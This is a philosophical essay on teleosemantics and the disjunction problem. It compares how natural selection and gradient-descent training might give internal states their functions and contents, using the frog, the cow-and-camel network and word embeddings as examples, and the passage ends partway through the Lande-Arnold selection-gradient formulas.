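# The disjunction problem in networks trained by gradient descent and in evolved organisms

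## The disjunction problem, and what a milder or harsher one would be

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind on which the content of an internal state (what it represents) depends on function, where function usually means whatever past selection favoured a thing for doing. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau, Fred Dretske and Karen Neander developed the best-known versions from the 1980s onwards, mostly with animals and people in mind. All these theories face the disjunction problem, a name that goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a state responds to both A and B, they must explain why it means A and is sometimes wrong, rather than meaning "A or B" and hardly ever being wrong.

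The same question comes up for artificial neural networks. Training shapes a network's internal states by repeatedly changing the network to reduce its errors. One can therefore ask whether the disjunction problem is milder or harsher for a network than for an animal shaped by natural selection. "Milder" has several meanings here, and the problem can be milder in one sense but not in another.

### The frog and the pellet

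A leopard frog shoots out its tongue at small dark things that move across its visual field. In a pond these are often flies, so the frog gets fed. A BB pellet would very likely trigger the same response. In *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, Bergman (2021) calls the state inside the frog that links eye to tongue R.

On the crude causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. Almost nobody holds this theory, but it shows how the disjunction problem arises. Flies cause R, so R represents flies. Pellets also cause R, so its content is "fly or pellet", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives a human example in which someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The paper becomes part of the content of that person's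 cat-state by causing it. The same applies to the cause of any other state, so misrepresentation is impossible on this theory.

That is a serious defect, since many philosophers think that a state which cannot misrepresent does not represent at all. Nor does it help to insist that only the right causes count. "Right" here just means "falling under the content", and the content is what the theory was supposed to deliver. Explaining error and explaining content are one job. (The problem is also wider than error. If talk of a friend's childhood dog makes a man think of his old cat, he has misrepresented nothing, yet the crude theory adds talk of dogs to what his cat-thoughts are about.)

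An appeal to function is meant to break the circle, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. A heart that has stopped pumping is still supposed to pump. Bergman's norm is that an entity is supposed to do something if its ancestors' doing it helps to explain why the lineage persisted and spread. When R occurred in ancestral frogs and a fly was there, the frogs ate and passed on the machinery that produces R. If R sometimes occurred in front of something like a pellet, that did not help the lineage. So R is supposed to occur when there is a fly, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

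Bergman restricts the norm to conditions that differ from one member of a family of states to the next. Ancestral frogs needed oxygen every time they caught a fly, but R presumably does not mean that there is oxygen. The restriction excludes oxygen because it is the same for every state in the family, while the fly's location differs from state to state.

Teleosemantics handles the pellet, but that was the easy case. Ancestral frogs benefited from producing R when a fly was present. They also benefited from producing it when food was present, since an inedible fly would have done them no good, and when a small, dark, moving thing was present, since responding to such things was how they caught flies. "Fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing" all pass the test, but they imply different errors. A snap at a pellet is a mistake if R means "fly" or if it means "food", but not if it means "small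 dark moving thing". A snap at a small edible beetle is a mistake only if R means "fly". This is content indeterminacy: the facts the theory appeals to are compatible with more than one content.

### Selection for and selection of

Fodor strengthened the complaint with the deliberately unrealistic assumption that, in the frog's habitat, all flies are small dark moving things and all small dark moving things are flies. Snapping at flies then benefits the frog exactly as much as snapping at small dark moving things, so the history of selection seems to provide no basis for choosing between them.

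The usual reply relies on a distinction that the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober explained in a 1984 book using a child's toy. *From Toys to Games* describes the toy as a stack of platforms with holes, widest at the top and narrowest at the base, holding balls of various sizes and colours. Fodor later retold the example with marbles, and Sober (2008) discussed that version in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*. Some of the marbles are round and some are square, and all the round ones but none of the square ones are red. If they are poured through a filter with round holes, only red marbles come out. But the filter does not sort by colour, because a round green marble would also have gone through.

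In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* red marbles and selection *for* roundness. There is selection of a trait when the things that have it do better on average than the things that lack it, and selection for a trait when having it causes them to do better. Redness and roundness are coextensive in this batch (exactly the same marbles have each), but only roundness explains which marbles got through.

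The same problem arises with hearts, which both pump blood and make thumping noises. In a population where some organisms have hearts and others have none, every organism with one of these traits also has the other. Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued in a 2010 book that natural selection cannot favour one of two such traits over the other. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replied that this confuses correlation with causation, and that biologists know how to separate the two. They could muffle the sound without affecting the pumping, or stop the pumping and keep the sound, and see which animals suffer. This seems right, and it refutes the claim that selection cannot, in principle, favour one coextensive trait over another.

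It helps much less with the frog. The heart's thumping is ruled out because it is a side effect that causes no benefit. Catching small dark moving things and swallowing food are not side effects. The frog got fed by responding to small dark moving things, so both belong to the causal story. Neander gives a parallel case in which a change in the haemoglobin of a population of antelopes raised their oxygen uptake, which let them move to higher ground, where richer summer pasture made them healthier and more fertile. There was selection for every link in that chain. The 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that this difficulty does not depend on coextensive properties. It would remain if half the small dark moving things in the pond were specks of dirt.

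One might hope that adding up costs and benefits would pick out a winner. Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, shows why it will not. He imagines a creature called Democritus with a mechanism that switches on whenever something orange and round is nearby, and makes him grab the thing and eat it. Most such things are peaches. The contribution to fitness from detecting any property F is

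P(F) × [w(on|F) × P(on|F) + w(off|F) × P(off|F)]

plus the same expression with "not F" in place of F. Here P is a probability and w is the fitness value of an outcome.

Suppose that in a hundred encounters Democritus meets ten orange round things, eight of them peaches and two of them rubber balls. Eating a peach adds 5 units of fitness, biting a ball subtracts 1, and not biting has no effect. If the mechanism is treated as a peach detector, it has eight hits worth 5 each and two false alarms worth minus 1 each, for a total of 38. If it is treated as a detector of orange round things, it has ten hits worth 3.8 each on average and no false alarms, which also totals 38. Changing F only reclassifies the same hundred events and leaves the total unchanged, so a theory that assigns a single content has to use something besides the total.

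### The user of the signal or the detector

The main dispute within teleosemantics is over what to bring in, and Millikan and Neander take opposite sides. Neander noticed that the candidate contents form a series. The frog responds to small dark moving things in order to catch flies, and catches flies in order to get food. She called contents near the perceptible end "low" and those near the benefit "high".

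Millikan specifies R's content at a high level. She divides the frog into a producer, the visual system that generates R, and a consumer, the machinery that uses R to aim the tongue. The consumer's function is to feed the frog. R's content is the condition that had to hold, on the occasions that mattered for selection, for the consumer to perform that function in its historically usual way. That condition was that frog food was present. So R means that there is food at a particular place, and the snap at the pellet is an error.

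Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates a view of this kind with vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes and respond by running into trees, looking up and looking down respectively. He supposes, without claiming it is true, that passing clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the eagle calls. On this view the call still means eagle, because looking up helps a monkey only when there is an eagle to see. Looking up needlessly does little harm and missing an eagle can be fatal, so a signal can be false most of the time and keep its content.

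This approach runs into trouble because success depends on many conditions. An infected fly might kill the frog, and so might a crow standing nearby, so R may then have to mean "food that is not infected, with no crow about". Neander's example was the male hoverfly that chases females. If his state represents whatever actually led to descendants, then he misrepresents when he chases an infertile female, or one that a bat is about to eat. Millikan answered that a content has to be something the producer can detect, and that nothing reaching the frog's eye indicates whether a fly is infected. Martínez thinks that producers can detect such elaborate conditions, in the sense of "detect" that Millikan needs. Papineau considers only the job specific to the consumer. Pumping, for example, is specific to the heart, while supplying oxygen also depends on the lungs. He takes the job of the frog's tongue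 machinery to be catching flying insects. Bergman asks why the job is not catching non-poisonous flying insects, since no other part of the frog has the job of keeping poison out.

Neander gives R a low-level content, roughly "something small, dark and moving". On her theory, R represents whatever the visual system was selected for responding to, where responding to a thing means that the thing causes the response. A frog's visual system is sensitive to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. A healthy frog that snaps at a pellet is therefore not in error. Error becomes rarer on this theory but remains possible. A frog with damage to the thalamus misrepresents when it lunges at an experimenter's hand or at its own limbs.

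Neander's theory has difficulty explaining why a visual state represents an object rather than the light or retinal activity the object causes. The visual system responds to small dark moving things by responding to a pattern of light, and it responds to the light through activity in the retina. Neander appealed to an asymmetry between means and ends. She argued that selection favoured the response to the light because it was a way of responding to the object, and not the other way round. Several critics doubt that this is consistent with the rest of her theory, or that it gives sensible results in every case.

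A thought experiment by Paul Pietroski shows how much the two views differ. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an enjoyable state caused by red things. Every morning these kimu climb the nearest hill to see something red, and so they happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory the state means that there are fewer snorf this way, a result she accepts, while on Neander's it means red. The kimu would walk up to a red flag planted among the snorf, which Pietroski takes as evidence that they have no notion of snorf. The case favours Neander, at least as a description of what is going on in the animal. But Millikan replies that a tortoise must somehow be able to think that there is food over there, even though no animal can see that a thing is nutritious.

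Bergman draws a gloomier lesson from the whole exchange. The two camps disagree about how to reach the right content, and they also disagree about which content is the right one to reach. (His own view is that some of this indeterminacy is real and harmless.)

### How training works

A neural network is a very large formula. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. They pass through layers of multiplication, addition and other simple operations, and come out as scores, say one for "cow" and one for "camel". The multipliers are the network's weights, and they usually start out random. In the most familiar kind of training, engineers supply examples with labels, which are the answers they want. The loss measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. It is large for a confident wrong answer and near zero for a confident right one. The training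 program then uses calculus to compute how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The new value of a weight w is w − η × ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this with more examples, often millions of times. The training distribution is the range of inputs it draws on and how often each kind appears. Patterns of numbers form in the middle layers because the weights that produce them lowered the loss, not because anyone wrote them. Whether that is enough to give the patterns functions, as natural selection gives functions to hearts, is disputed.

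### Three ways for properties to coincide

Fodor's assumption that flies and small dark moving things always go together covers several different situations, which leave a learner or a lineage with different prospects. Most of the examples below come from Dretske, Fodor and their critics, and are sorted here to compare animals with networks.

Two properties that coincide in a system's history are separable cues if they reach the system through different parts of its input. Suppose that in a collection of photographs every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The animal and the ground occupy different pixels, and a network trained on the photographs could come to depend on the cow's shape, on the green beneath it, or on a mixture of the two. A single photograph of a cow on a beach would give some evidence of which. Smallness, darkness and movement are also separable cues for the frog,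 since a small dark thing can keep still.

Dretske's example of ocean bacteria shows how a system could come to have separable cues and why that may not help much. The bacteria do badly in oxygen, and they contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field and steer them down into sediment with very little oxygen. Dretske asked what would follow if such a creature could also detect the bottom by its dimness. The field and the dimness would then be separable cues, because an experimenter could change one without changing the other. But one could still say that the bacterium's state has the function of indicating "magnetic north or reduced light", which again leaves out the sediment. Dretske's remedy was learning. If a creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same distant condition, there is no complete list of cues for its state to mean. Barry Loewer objected that learning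 ends at death, so the list is complete then. By the same reasoning, a network's list is complete once engineers stop changing its weights.

The problem is harder for properties behind one cue, meaning properties that differ in the world but produce the same input. The ordinary bacterium, which has only its magnets to guide it, is a clear example. If a bar magnet is held nearby, the bacterium will swim up to its death, because the magnet's field affects it in the same way as the earth's. Similarly, a fly and a pellet at a suitable distance produce the same input to a frog's eye, as a cow and a good fibreglass cow would to a network if their photographs matched pixel for pixel. Further looking would not help in these cases, because the frog would need another sense and the network another kind of input.

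However, things that produce the same input may still differ in their consequences. A fly and a pellet can look exactly alike to a frog, but only the fly feeds it, and this affects which frogs leave offspring. Millikan and Neander again disagree about whether this bears on content. Millikan's theory bases content on the consequences, while Neander's holds that a difference the visual system was never sensitive to cannot enter the content of a visual state.

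The last case is that of properties that coincide in every possible instance. Fodor's example is having three sides and having three angles, for closed plane figures. A similar example for a network that takes whole numbers in decimal digits is being divisible by two and ending in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. No new example could separate such properties, whatever the organism's senses or the network's inputs, because nothing could have one without the other. Fodor concluded that selection is too coarse to fix contents as fine-grained as those of human thought.

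An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry answers Fodor with a dilemma. If the two properties do not differ in what they can cause, then on one respectable view they are a single property under two names, and a theory about what states refer to has nothing left to explain. If they do differ, one of them can figure in a history of selection without the other. Fodor also mentioned creatures with hearts and creatures with kidneys, which he took to coincide as a matter of natural law. These properties differ in what they can cause, since a heart and a kidney do very different things. The dilemma mostly resolves the triangle example. It is less helpful in explaining the difference between thinking of something as three-sided and thinking of it as three-angled, which its defenders have to attribute to how the thought is built.

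### What "milder" could mean

The claim that networks have a milder disjunction problem than frogs might mean that fewer contents are compatible with all the facts about a network's state than with all the facts about a frog's. These facts are every event in the state's history and every causal relation among those events, whether or not anyone knows about them. If both "fly" and "small dark moving thing" are compatible with the facts about the frog's state, but only one content is compatible with the facts about the network's, then the network has the milder problem in this sense.

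They might instead mean that it is easier to find out which content is right. Sober, in reply to Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini, distinguishes whether there is a truth from whether we can discover it. He reads their complaint about pumping and thumping as the claim that there is no truth to discover, not that it is hidden from us. Sober thinks there is one, though it may be hard to establish for a population that died out long ago. So a content can be fully determinate even if no one can find out what it is. Complete records could also prove that a history favoured two contents equally. Better records would make the problem milder for the investigator but leave the state just as indeterminate.

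Calling the disjunction problem milder might also mean that the resulting content is more plausible. Martínez distinguishes the indeterminacy problem, where a theory allows several contents although only one is correct, from the adequacy problem, where it allows a content that is not credible. A theory can solve the first problem in a way that creates the second. If it says that R's only content is a pattern of excitation in the frog's own retina, the content is determinate, but hardly anyone will believe it. Bergman thinks that simple theories usually leave content indeterminate, while elaborate ones usually settle on the wrong content.

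In one invented case, a system does better in two of these senses and worse in the other. The case compares Democritus with a robot that picks peaches. Engineers trained the robot's network only on computer-drawn pictures of orange discs among shapes of other colours, with the discs labelled "pick". They used no peaches or photographs of peaches in the training. We will assume for the sake of argument that training confers functions, and judge both systems by the same simple rule, that a state means whatever helps to explain its past success.

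For Democritus, the rule leaves peaches, food and orange round things as candidates, and his ancestors left no records to consult. For the robot, it leaves only orange discs in an image, or at most a few equivalent descriptions, and anyone can check this by reading the drawing program. But the farmer bought the robot to pick peaches, and that is its deployment function, the work its users put it to. "There is an orange disc in this image" seems a poor account of what a state that steers a mechanical arm towards fruit is about. "Peach" would be a better one, but the robot's history cannot supply that content.

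Perhaps "orange disc" is exactly the right content for such a machine, and peaches matter to the farmer but not to the robot. Martínez thinks that intuitions about very simple states are coarse, and they may be too coarse to rule this answer out. On this view, the robot does better than Democritus in all three senses. Anyone who rejects it has to say what, besides the history of training, could make peaches part of the content.

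## Whether training gives a network's internal states functions

The frog's state R can be mistaken because it has a function, and it has that function because of what happened to earlier frogs. A network has no earlier generations, so unless training gives its states functions in some other way, it has no disjunction problem to compare with the frog's.

A network learning to tell cows from camels provides a small test case for the theories. During training, it receives a photograph of a cow standing on grass and gives "cow" too low a score. Training then adjusts the network's weights. One adjustment raises the weight on a connection that carries a signal about greenness to the "cow" score from 0.30 to 0.31. Does that connection now have a function?

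### The selected-effects theory

Most teleosemanticists accept the selected-effects theory, on which a trait's function is the effect that selection favoured it for. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, finds a clear early statement of the theory in the work of biologist Francisco Ayala. Honeybees have stingers now because stingers protected colonies in the past, so the function of a stinger is to protect the colony. A deformed stinger has the same function because it has the same history.

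The philosopher Larry Wright proposed a looser version in 1973, in which, roughly, a thing has a function if it is there because of something it does. Christopher Boorse objected with the example of a laboratory hose that leaks poisonous gas. The leak persists because the gas knocks out anyone who comes to mend it, but nobody would call that its function. Millikan and Neander each concluded that functions require selection of one variant over another, which did not happen with the leak.

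Millikan's definition is the more exact. As Roloff (2023) explains in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, it applies to things that belong to a family whose members share a character C through some chain of copying. Such a thing has the function F if three conditions hold:

1. Some of its ancestors did F.
2. Having C went together with doing F in a group that included those ancestors and also things without C, and this was partly because C directly caused the ancestors to do F.
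3. This correlation helps to explain why the thing exists, for instance by explaining why its family spread.

Roughly, B is a copy of A if B resembles A in some respect because of how A was, so that if A had been different in that respect, B would have been correspondingly different. Photocopies and genes are copies in this sense. A person's left arm is not a copy of a parent's left arm, since parents who lost their left arm in childhood still have children with two arms. A further clause covers arms and hearts because they are produced by genes that are copies and have the function of building them.

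Gradient descent seems to offer nothing of this kind. There is only one network, and when the program changes a weight from 0.30 to 0.31, it doesn't eliminate a rival network with 0.29. The new value could be called a slightly altered copy of the old one, in the sense that a different old value would have led to a different new one, but copying in this sense is not enough for a function. Millikan noticed that the earth copies itself in the same way. Its position and velocity this year produce the same position and velocity next year, but they have no function because nothing selected the earth over things with a different character. The connection in the cow network seems to lack a function for the same reason.

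### Improvement without losers

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) think this obstacle is not serious. They argue that large language models broadly satisfy the teleosemantic conditions on representation. Training tends to retain weights that reduce prediction error, much as natural selection tends to retain traits that raise fitness, so they take the function of a configuration of weights to be its role in reducing that error. They mention a crucial difference, which is that mutations are random while gradient descent moves the weights towards lower error. They doubt that this matters to teleosemantics, since both processes give a clear sense of a goal and of what it would be to pursue it normally or abnormally.

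They are right about randomness, since none of Millikan's three conditions requires variants to arise by chance. If mutations tended to be helpful but the better variants still had to displace the worse, the winners would still have functions. But directed change makes that displacement unnecessary. The program calculates which way to change a weight and changes it, rather than building one network with a weight of 0.29 and another with 0.31 and discarding whichever does worse. Ordinary gradient descent does not really retain good configurations either, since each step overwrites the previous one. A clear goal is not evidence of selection, because it may just be the goal the engineers had when they chose the loss.

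### Retention in place of copying

Garson loosens the theory so that a trait can have a function without having been copied. On his generalised version, a trait's function is whatever activity helped it to be copied more than others, or to last when others did not, within a biological population. He does this because brains have functions too recent for evolution to explain. For example, a patch of cortex called the visual word form area helps people to read, but writing has not existed for long enough for the area to have evolved that function.

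Roloff repeats an example that Garson used in a later book. An octopus has a neuron that fires when it sees a crab. One synapse (a junction between neurons) leads from it to attack, and another, equally strong, leads to retreat. When the octopus attacks a crab and gets hurt, the pain inhibits the attack synapse. The retreat synapse has outlasted the attack synapse because of what it does, so its function is now to cause retreat from crabs, even though neither synapse has copied itself.

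Connections in real brains compete in a similar way. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel covered one eye of newborn kittens for the first few months of life, and most cells in the kittens' visual cortex ended up responding only to the open eye. The covered eye loses its connections because the other eye is active. Disuse alone doesn't explain the loss, since kittens raised in total darkness keep nearly normal responses to both eyes.

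Garson contrasts this with what he calls neural construction, in which the brain adds and strengthens synapses where there is a use for them, without others having to lose out. For example, under the rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, the synapse between two neurons grows stronger when one repeatedly helps to fire the other. Garson denies that neural construction gives a synapse a function. Almost any synapse that is used a lot becomes likelier to be used again, so if this were enough, nearly every active synapse would have a function, which is the same problem that Boorse raised with his example of the leaking hose.

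Gradient descent fits neither description well. Like construction, it is directed: the program strengthens a connection because more strength there would help, not because a weaker alternative failed. But unlike Hebb's rule, which takes no account of whether the resulting behaviour succeeds, gradient descent depends on the network's errors, as the octopus's learning depends on pain. Garson and Papineau draw the line at this feedback in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*. They accept that conditioning by reward creates functions through selection, but deny that Hebbian learning does, because no feedback loop strengthens the synapses for having some effect.

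Garson's theory therefore gives an odd answer about the cow photograph. Suppose the update strengthens the connection from greenness and, a little less, a connection from the cow's shape. Neither is weakened, so this looks like construction. If the update instead strengthens the greenness connection and weakens the shape connection, it looks more like what happened in the octopus. Whether the greenness connection gets a function would then depend on which other connection it is compared with, and the answer might change at the next photograph. This is coherent, but it is an unstable basis for a theory of content.

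### Populations, and rocks on a beach

If functions don't require copying, too many things might have them. Justine Kingsbury gives the example of a beach where soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain. The hard rocks last because they are hard, but resisting erosion is surely not their function. Garson answers that selection happens only in populations, whose members must affect one another's chances of reproducing or surviving. One rock's rate of erosion doesn't affect the other rocks, whereas synapses do affect one another.

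Weights affect one another too. They all contribute to a single measure of error, so if the connection from greenness already gets most of the cows right, there is little error left to strengthen the connection from shape. It is also unusually clear which weights belong to the group, because gradient descent changes the weights of one network and no others. Roloff complains that Garson gives no principled way to say which population a neuron belongs to. A neuron's survival depends on the animal it is in, and so on that animal's competitors, whose neurons would then seem to belong to the same population.

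What weights lack is any obvious way to die. A synapse can disappear, but a weight normally stays where it is while its value changes. One has to count a connection as surviving when it is strong and as losing when it is weak. (Garson also restricts his theory to biological populations. That excludes networks by definition, but it does not tell us why they should be any different.)

It is doubtful whether the population requirement rules out functions even for rocks. Neander imagined a pile of rocks that waves knock together, so that the harder ones wear down the softer. Garson replied that each rock in a pile affects only its neighbours, whereas most members of a true population affect several others. Roloff answers with a pile of three rocks, each touching the other two. Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, imagines rocks so small that every wave lifts and mixes them,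 so any rock may strike any other. Garson would apparently have to say that the small rocks form a population and the pile of large ones does not. Bourrat adds that biologists do not generally require interaction. Sober described two plants at the edge of a desert that struggle against each other merely by differing in how well they withstand drought. Two strains of bacteria in unlimited broth also undergo selection if one divides faster.

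Bourrat concludes that the rocks do have the function of resisting erosion, but he considers it an uninteresting one. He suggests that functions come in degrees, depending on how much adaptation selection has produced. On this view, the cow network's connection has a function after one photograph, though only to a minute degree. The view also suggests that a fully trained network would have functions to a higher degree than one might expect. Bourrat thinks selection without reproduction is feeble because a lucky change in one rock cannot spread to the others, so improvements never build on one another. In gradient descent they do, because each change is made to the same network and builds on the changes before it.

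Roloff has a different worry about basing functions on persistence. When an individual outlasts its rivals, nearly all its properties last with it, so selection picks out the whole individual rather than a trait. This fits the case where engineers train many networks and keep the one with the lowest error, since they keep whatever made that network good along with everything else about it. But Sober's distinction between selection for and selection of still applies. A hard grey rock that outlasts softer ones does so because it is hard, not because it is grey. Selection among whole individuals makes it harder to find out which property mattered, but it need not make the answer indeterminate.

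### Functions that come from the training program

Roloff prefers to use Millikan's notion of a derived proper function. A chameleon on a background that no chameleon has met before may turn a colour that no chameleon has been before. Selection never favoured that colour, but it did favour the mechanism in the skin that matches the animal to its background. Because this mechanism has the function of producing colours that hide the chameleon, the new colour has the function of hiding it. Roloff suggests that brains likewise have an evolved mechanism for strengthening connections that led to successful behaviour, and that a strengthened connection inherits its function from this mechanism. This account does not require a population of synapses or repeated rounds of selection.

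One can extend the idea to networks. Engineers have copied gradient descent from project to project for decades, largely because it produces networks that make few errors. A gradient descent program therefore belongs to a family of copies that spread because of what earlier copies did, as Millikan's definition requires. If its function is to change weights to lower the loss on whatever examples it receives, the connection from greenness gets a derived function as soon as its weight rises to 0.31. That function is to help lower the loss on these photographs, and the connection can have it without having outcompeted any other.

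This seems a better answer to the population problem than looking for a struggle for existence among weights. Its drawback is that derived functions are vague. Garson asks whether the visual word form area would derive its function from a mechanism for recognising shapes, for communicating, or for tracking any correlation at all, and the choice is not obvious. For a network, we at least know what the mechanism is. But the function of helping to lower the loss does not determine whether the connection is supposed to signal green pixels, grass or cows, since signalling any of them would lower the loss on these photographs.

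The philosopher Mallory has applied Millikan's theory to Word2Vec, an algorithm that Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013. It was one of the first widely used ways of turning words into lists of numbers, called embeddings. In one version, the network has to predict which words will occur near a given word, and training adjusts the embeddings until it does this well. Words that occur near similar words end up with similar embeddings.

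Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* argues that word embeddings are what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe how things are and direct what to do at the same time. The descriptive part of their content consists of facts about the contexts in which a word appears. On this account, the embedding of "cow" has a definite content, but it is about the word and its neighbours rather than about cows. Mallory also argues that embeddings meet Millikan's conditions for iconic representation, because transformations from one embedding to another correspond to transformations in what they represent.

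This last point may help with single updates. If the program processes "cow" next to "milk" and slightly shifts the numbers for "cow", the new numbers may never have occurred before. They can still have content, just as a pointer on a dial can indicate a value it has never indicated before. But this requires that the mechanisms producing and using embeddings have the function of maintaining the correspondence, which again raises the question of where those functions come from. The abstract of an earlier talk by Mallory, on a Umeå University page, lists the role of intentions in the functions of artefacts among its topics.

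### Functions of the whole system

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) bases his theory on the functions of whole systems, which avoids the question of whether a single synapse or weight was selected over others. The contents of a system's inner states depend on how those states help to explain its performing these functions. An output is a "stabilised function" of a system if the system's production of it has been systematically stabilised because the output contributed to evolutionary success, contributed through learning to the system's disposition to produce it, or helped an organism to stay alive.

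Shea illustrates the second with a laboratory task. A person earns 100 points for touching a screen inside one circle and loses 100 for touching it inside another circle that overlaps the first. People come to touch mostly where the reward is greatest. An explanation of why they now do so mentions what earlier touches earned, but it need not explain why people care about points. Similarly, an explanation of how training stabilised a network's answers can mention the loss without explaining why engineers wanted it low.

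Shea also requires robustness, which means that the system produces the outcome in response to a range of different inputs and under a range of relevant conditions. He calls an outcome that is both robust and stabilised a task function. Reacting to both 20 and 19.5 degrees is not enough to make a system's response robust, because slight variations on one input do not count as different inputs. A trained network that recognises cows from the front and the side, in sunlight and in fog, has a better claim to robustness.

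A single update does not meet Shea's conditions for a task function. After training on one photograph, the network is barely more likely to output "cow" when shown a cow, and it does not do so robustly. Shea allows that learning from one episode is possible in some cases. He also allows that an outcome close to the target can help stabilise the target outcome, which fits gradient descent, since it mostly works by making wrong answers slightly less wrong. So a single update can be part of the history that gives the network a task function, but it does not give anything a task function by itself. This seems right, since we would not expect one generation of frogs to settle what R means either.

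Of the historical accounts, Shea's is the easiest for a network trained by gradient descent to satisfy. It does not require copying or a population, and it counts learning from feedback whether or not the learner is alive. But the result of applying the account depends on how one describes the outcome that training stabilised. If the outcome was answering "cow" to cows, an internal state that tracks cow shapes helps to explain the network's success. But if every cow in the training images stands on grass, a state that tracks greenness also helps to explain it.

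### The case against history

Shea mentions deliberate design as another source of task functions. Engineers could build a robot that reliably finds its way to a power source and uses the energy to blow itself up. No feedback process would stabilise that behaviour, but it would still be the robot's function. Shea sets design aside because it depends on what designers think and want, and he is trying to explain how anything comes to have content in the first place. Someone who only wants to know what a network's states represent may not have that reason to exclude it.

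Networks are artefacts, and artefacts normally get their functions from the people who make and use them. A clockmaker who puts a spring in a clock knows what the spring is there to do. Engineers choose a network's architecture, examples and loss, but gradient descent sets the weights. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, Hurshman, who published *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* in 2024, argues that the components of opaque networks do not get functions from anyone's intentions, because engineers lack the beliefs about inner mechanisms that such intentions would require. This seems plausible for the connection from greenness, since nobody knew it would be there and so nobody intended it to do anything.

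In the abstract, the author replies that people's intentions can give components functions indirectly. A system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict the next word. A component has the deployment function of doing Y if doing Y helps the system perform its own deployment function. For example, ancient Roman concrete is unusually durable in seawater because minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans wanted concrete that would last in the sea but did not know about these structures. The author contends that forming them was still a function of the minerals.

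The author thinks a theory of functions for this purpose should meet three requirements. It should be normative, so that a component can malfunction and not merely play a different causal role. It should allow misrepresentation. It should also fit the explanations in which researchers talk about representation. The author thinks functions from a causal history (etiological functions) meet only the first two requirements. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, want to predict failures and make systems more useful, and the author regards these concerns as largely ahistorical.

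The first two requirements may be harder to meet without history than the abstract suggests. Suppose that part of a network has stopped responding to cows. It no longer contributes anything, so by the definition it seems to have no function, but we want to say that it has a function and is failing to perform it. The obvious fix is to define its function by what it contributed before the fault, or by what the same part contributes in other copies of the network. Either could work, but the first relies on some history, if only the history of the part's use.

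On the third requirement, the interests of interpretability researchers may be partly historical. Someone who wants to know why the network misses a cow on a beach will learn a good deal from the fact that every cow in its training photographs stood on grass. A researcher could in principle predict the same failure from the present mechanism alone, but knowing what was in the photographs makes it easier to know where to look.

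### Greenness, grass and cows

If functions come from training, the history of training limits what a state can represent. The greenness signal could have the function of indicating green pixels, grass or cows, because all of these figured in how it came to lower the loss. It could not have the function of indicating golf courses if there were none in the photographs and nothing else in the network's history involved them. The history fixes the list of candidates, but the list may still be long, and theories may disagree about which candidates to exclude. Millikan and Neander would disagree about the signal much as they do about the frog.

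Which internal states have deployment functions depends on how the network is used. Suppose one farmer uses the network to find cows on a beach and another uses it to find them in a meadow. The signal about greenness does not help on the beach, so it has no deployment function there, but it may have one in the meadow. People's stated aims can also determine a function much more precisely than natural selection can. The second farmer might specify living cows and not fibreglass ones, in which case the system is for finding living cows.

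The system's overall purpose is clear, but it does not settle what the component is for. In the meadow, the component's signal helps to find cows by responding to greenness, by indicating grass, and by indicating where cows are likely to be. These descriptions range from low to high contents, as they do for the frog. The farmer's intention is also a mental state with a content, and a teleosemanticist who explains that content by selection will have to face Fodor's question about the farmer. Shea's definition allows both training and design to confer task functions, and he accepts that different sources of function can conflict. A rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate its own brain acquires a function that does nothing for its survival. Anyone who accepts such conflicts in networks may have to accept that a signal has one content from training and another from use.

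The remaining possibility is that Hurshman is right about intentions and that training confers no functions either. The signal about greenness would still carry information and affect the answer. But it would not be supposed to do anything, so it could not be in error when it responds to an empty lawn. The network would have no disjunction problem, so it could not have a milder one than the frog's.

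## How natural selection and gradient descent tell properties apart

If training gives a network's states functions, how narrowly those functions fix a state's content depends on how training treats properties that usually occur together. Fodor claimed that natural selection cannot distinguish coextensive traits, and Sober replied that it favours whichever of them causes the benefit. Biologists have a standard method for estimating which trait caused the benefit, and the method has a close analogue in gradient descent.

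### Selection on correlated traits

When larger animals are more likely to survive a hard winter, and larger animals also tend to have longer tails, the survivors will have longer tails on average even if tail length does not affect survival. *Selection on Multiple Traits*, an online note to a CSHL Press textbook on evolution, uses the example of body size and tail length to introduce a method from Lande and Arnold's *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (1983).

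The method starts from the selection differential of each trait, which is the average among the survivors minus the average before selection. These differentials form a list s. The variances of the traits, and the covariances between them, form a matrix P. The selection gradients are then

β = P⁻¹s

where P⁻¹ is the inverse of P. A trait's gradient measures how much relative fitness changes with that trait when the other measured traits stay the same. For two traits measured in standard deviations, with correlation r, the formula becomes

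β₁ = (s₁ − r·s₂) / (1 − r²) and β₂ = (s₂ − r·s₁) / (1 − r²).

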